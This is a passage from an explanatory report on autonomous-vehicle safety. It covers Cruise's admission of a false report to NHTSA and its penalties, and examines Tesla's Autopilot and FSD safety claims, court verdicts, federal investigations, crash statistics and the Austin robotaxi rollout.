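Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise released in January 2024, drew on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. In response, Cruise accepted the findings and said it was "profoundly remorseful". It also reported that it had updated its software and that nine people, including senior managers, had left in December.

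The finding on intent deserves some caution because the law firm was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed none of the regulators. Smith also noticed that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but didn't describe GM's.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted to providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This criminal charge went further than Cruise's lawyers had. The case rested on the written report from the day after the crash. The prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had cut the video short in the briefing. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and run a safety compliance program. In return, the government deferred prosecution for three years, provided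 the company kept to the agreement.

NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on September 30, Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. Cruise also had to file regular reports on its operations and meet the agency every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). Under the settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four to add missing details about how the automated system had behaved, so its reporting problem extended beyond a single crash. In California, Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a case that carried a possible $1.5 million fine, Fortune (2024) reported.

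The two federal penalties totaled $2 million, which was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that Fortune (2024) reports GM had put into Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the driverless service in the city where the company had planned to grow.

On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the crash was at most part of the reason. GM planned to fold Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance program, which includes the Super Cruise system.

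## Tesla's safety claims, 2016 to 2026, and Kerr's part in covering them

Tesla has sold driver assistance for more than a decade, and most of its safety claims are about software working with a human driver. Kerr wrote little about those claims for NPR. KUOW's page for her lists ten NPR stories. Three are about ventures or politics involving Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and none are about Autopilot.

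One of the three, Michigan Public's *With Trump's win, Elon Musk stands to benefit* (2024), ran two days after the presidential election and has a short passage on Tesla. In it, Kerr asked what would happen to the federal investigations of Musk's companies under a president he had spent more than $100 million helping to elect. She reported that the Justice Department had investigated Tesla for allegedly misleading consumers about what its cars could do on their own. NHTSA had investigated Autopilot, which people had blamed for several fatal crashes, and the inquiry led to a recall of more than 2 million vehicles in 2023.

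Kerr wrote that Musk responded to that recall by posting "the fun police made us do it (sigh)". According to Autoblog (2022), he had posted those words in February 2022 about a different recall. The earlier recall concerned Boombox, a feature that let owners play sounds through an outside speaker, and a safety standard that requires electric cars to make a noise to alert pedestrians. Unless Musk repeated the joke in 2023, Kerr attached it to the wrong recall, which makes Musk look flippant about an inquiry into deaths.

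Kerr also shares a byline with two other reporters on a 2025 Guardian article about Tesla's robotaxi launch in Austin, Texas. The findings below come from regulators, courts and other reporters.

### The 40% figure

Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when his Model S, with Autopilot on, drove under a truck that was crossing the highway. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reported that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot. Tesla used that figure for years, including in March 2018, after another driver died using Autopilot in California.

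NHTSA had compared the same group of cars before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, without checking whether it was on when a car crashed. In May 2018 the agency said it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was.

Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued for the underlying data and published a reanalysis in February 2019. Tesla had supplied records for 43,781 cars, but many lacked a mileage reading from just before the installation. NHTSA had counted those cars' crashes before the installation but left out some or all of the miles they had driven by then. Suppose a group of cars has 10 crashes over 10 million miles, but half of the miles are missing from the records. The crash rate would appear to be 2 per million miles instead of 1, so a later period with a true rate of 1 would look like an improvement.

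Only 5,714 cars had complete records. Among those, the rate of airbag crashes rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had excluded most of the cars. That does make 59% an unreliable estimate of Autosteer's effect, because the remaining cars had few crashes and may have been unusual. But the 40% figure is also unreliable, because it depended on the incomplete records.

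### What the names promised

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving and released a video that opened with "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." A senior Tesla engineer later testified that the company had mapped the route in advance, and that the video portrayed what Tesla might build rather than what customers could use. Tesla told drivers in its manuals and dashboard warnings to stay attentive and be ready to take over.

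In April 2024, NHTSA closed the Autopilot inquiry that Kerr mentioned. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. It also criticized the name, which suggests that the driver is not in control. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the extra alerts added by the recall were enough to keep drivers watching the road, partly because cars with the update had kept crashing.

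California's DMV concluded in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers. Tesla avoided a sales suspension there by changing how it used the Autopilot name. It had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving, which is a fairer description, but it did so years after many owners had paid for the package.

Some of those owners are suing. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to break up their class action, arguing that nobody has shown that every member saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Tesla could win that argument even if the statement was false.

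### Two juries

The first American jury to hear a case over a fatal crash allegedly involving Autopilot sided with Tesla. Micah Lee was driving a Model 3 east of Los Angeles in 2019 when it left the highway at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers were badly hurt. Their lawyers argued that Autopilot had steered the car off the road and that Tesla had known it could malfunction. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury found, nine to three, that Autopilot had no manufacturing defect.

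Autopilot's role was easier to establish in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports these details and the award.

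Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road, and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The company said that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee accepted blame but testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected it to brake for an obstacle.

The plaintiffs built their case on that expectation, arguing that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors that even the word "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

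In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and McGee the rest. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The two verdicts are compatible because Lee's jury decided whether that car had a manufacturing defect, while the Florida jury considered Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings. Neither verdict is evidence of how often people crash while using Autopilot. But the Florida jury did reject Tesla's position that the company is not at fault when a driver is inattentive, at least where the product made the inattention more likely.

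Tesla asked for a reversal within weeks, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page. In its brief, the Chamber warns against making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry.

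The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part of the award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, particularly as the jury mainly blamed the driver. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to throw out the whole judgment or else limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million if it were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of compensatory damages, but it would change nothing if based on the full $129 million, because it would then allow $387 million in punitive damages.

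### NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two main defect investigations into FSD, the more capable of Tesla's driver-assistance packages. Each covers most of the Teslas in the United States that have had it.

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 17, 2024 | October 7, 2025 |
| Vehicles | 2.41 million at first, 3.20 million since March 2026 | 2.88 million |
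| Crashes identified | 9 | 14 |
| Injuries | 1 | 23 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Latest known stage | Engineering analysis, since March 2026 | Preliminary evaluation, as of December 2025 |

The first investigation concerns how FSD performs when its cameras can't see well. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone, with software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the picture and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's records revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

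Drivers looking through a clean windshield may see the road clearly and not realize that the cameras can't, which weakens the argument that a human is always there to step in. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter NHTSA sent Tesla in July, also notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known FSD was impaired or that they needed to act.

The one death occurred on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later and began work on an improved detection system the following day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla told investors that its "breakthrough" method of reading light directly from the camera sensor eliminated the problem with glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In July, NHTSA asked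 for test results and everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title seems to conflict with Tesla's decision to remove radar from its cars, but NHTSA hasn't published the contents.

A recall typically follows an engineering analysis, as Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes, but Tesla investigations can also end without a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

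The second investigation is about cars that run red lights or steer into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes six crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light, at least some of them after stopping first. This failure is hard to supervise because a driver who sees the car stop at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off again before the light changes. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there.

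NHTSA started with 58 reports, including 44 complaints from the public. By December it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies, and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Complaints are allegations, and none of these counts is a rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the FSD mileage in both investigations.

The crash counts may be too low as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in how it stored and labeled data had prevented it from identifying every crash with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also opened a query into crash reports that Tesla had filed late (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

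People keep dying in crashes where a driver may have been using one of these systems. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal records, but redactions limit the public details. A system can be engaged without having caused the crash. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators backed Tesla's account that the driver of a Model 3 that hit a Texas house had floored the accelerator.

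### Tesla's own statistics

Tesla's main defense is that its customers crash less often when they use its software. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one every 993,000 miles in Teslas without it and one every 702,000 miles for American drivers overall. That November, it reported one major collision about every 5 million miles driven with FSD, compared with a national average of one every 699,000.

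Taken at face value, Tesla's figures imply that drivers using Autopilot crashed about a ninth as often as the average American driver and less than a sixth as often as Tesla drivers not using it. The second comparison is better because it includes only Teslas, but it still favors Autopilot because people use it mainly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent.

The FSD numbers are more useful on this point because FSD also handles city streets. Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and they may take over well before a difficult junction or in heavy rain. The miles driven on FSD would then be easier than average.

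Tesla's figures may also miss some of the worst crashes, because they rely on data the cars send back to the company, and a violent impact can destroy the equipment that sends it. In 2026, the office of Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat and longtime critic of Tesla, released a letter that made this argument and pointed out that Tesla acknowledges the problem in its own safety report. But the figures would have to omit most of the serious crashes to account for a sevenfold gap, which seems unlikely. Road type and drivers' choices are probably larger problems.

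Tesla could settle much of this by releasing crash and mileage data, broken down by road type, weather and software version, for outside researchers to check. Without that data, the statistics could mean that FSD makes an attentive driver safer or that it adds little. They measure the driver and the software together, so they can't show how safe the software would be alone.

### Robotaxis in Austin

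Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 using about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The next month, Musk told investors that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators approved.

At the end of 2025, Tesla was running its service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, which together hold about 3% of the US population. The Bay Area cars had a human in the driver's seat, so they hardly counted toward the forecast. Texas regulators bear little of the blame for the shortfall, because the state had few restrictions on driverless cars when the service started.

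Tesla started removing the monitors from some Austin cars in January 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that in October the service was still limited to a few cities and sometimes still used monitors. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. That figure is rough, because the agency had given the same number a month earlier for just one model, the Cybercab.

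By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis to NHTSA. Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by then, which works out to 17.5 crashes per million miles. That rate can't be compared with police-reported figures for human drivers, because it includes minor bumps and monitors were aboard for nearly all of those miles. Tesla had its descriptions of the crashes redacted, so outsiders couldn't tell which were serious or who was at fault.

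The service has since grown quickly. Su (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese report on Tesla's earnings, reports that the cars had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometers, or about 2 million miles, without a driver by the end of September, most of it in the previous three months. Waymo had driven more than 130 times as far by June. Human drivers would have about eight injury crashes in 2 million miles by the benchmark Waymo uses for its own cities, so Tesla's record is only now becoming long enough for a rough comparison of injuries and is still far too short for a comparison of deaths.

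A petitioner alleged to NHTSA in September that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, no crashes, and three videos the petitioner provided as evidence. The agency hasn't decided whether to open a full investigation. The allegation is worth checking even without a crash, because obeying the speed limit near a school is a basic rule for a driverless car.

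Tesla put its first Cybercabs, robotaxis with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into service in Austin on September 3. The same day, NHTSA opened a query into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards, including whether it had decided that some standards didn't apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Because the Cybercab has no pedals, Tesla won't be able to argue after a crash that the driver had a foot on the accelerator, as it did in Florida and Texas.

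Tesla now promises to bring unsupervised FSD to customers' own cars in 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). The skipped question was about upgrades for cars with HW3, an older version of Tesla's onboard computer. Tesla had sold those cars, too, on the promise that they had the hardware to drive themselves. Su reports that FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, all for the version that a human must supervise.
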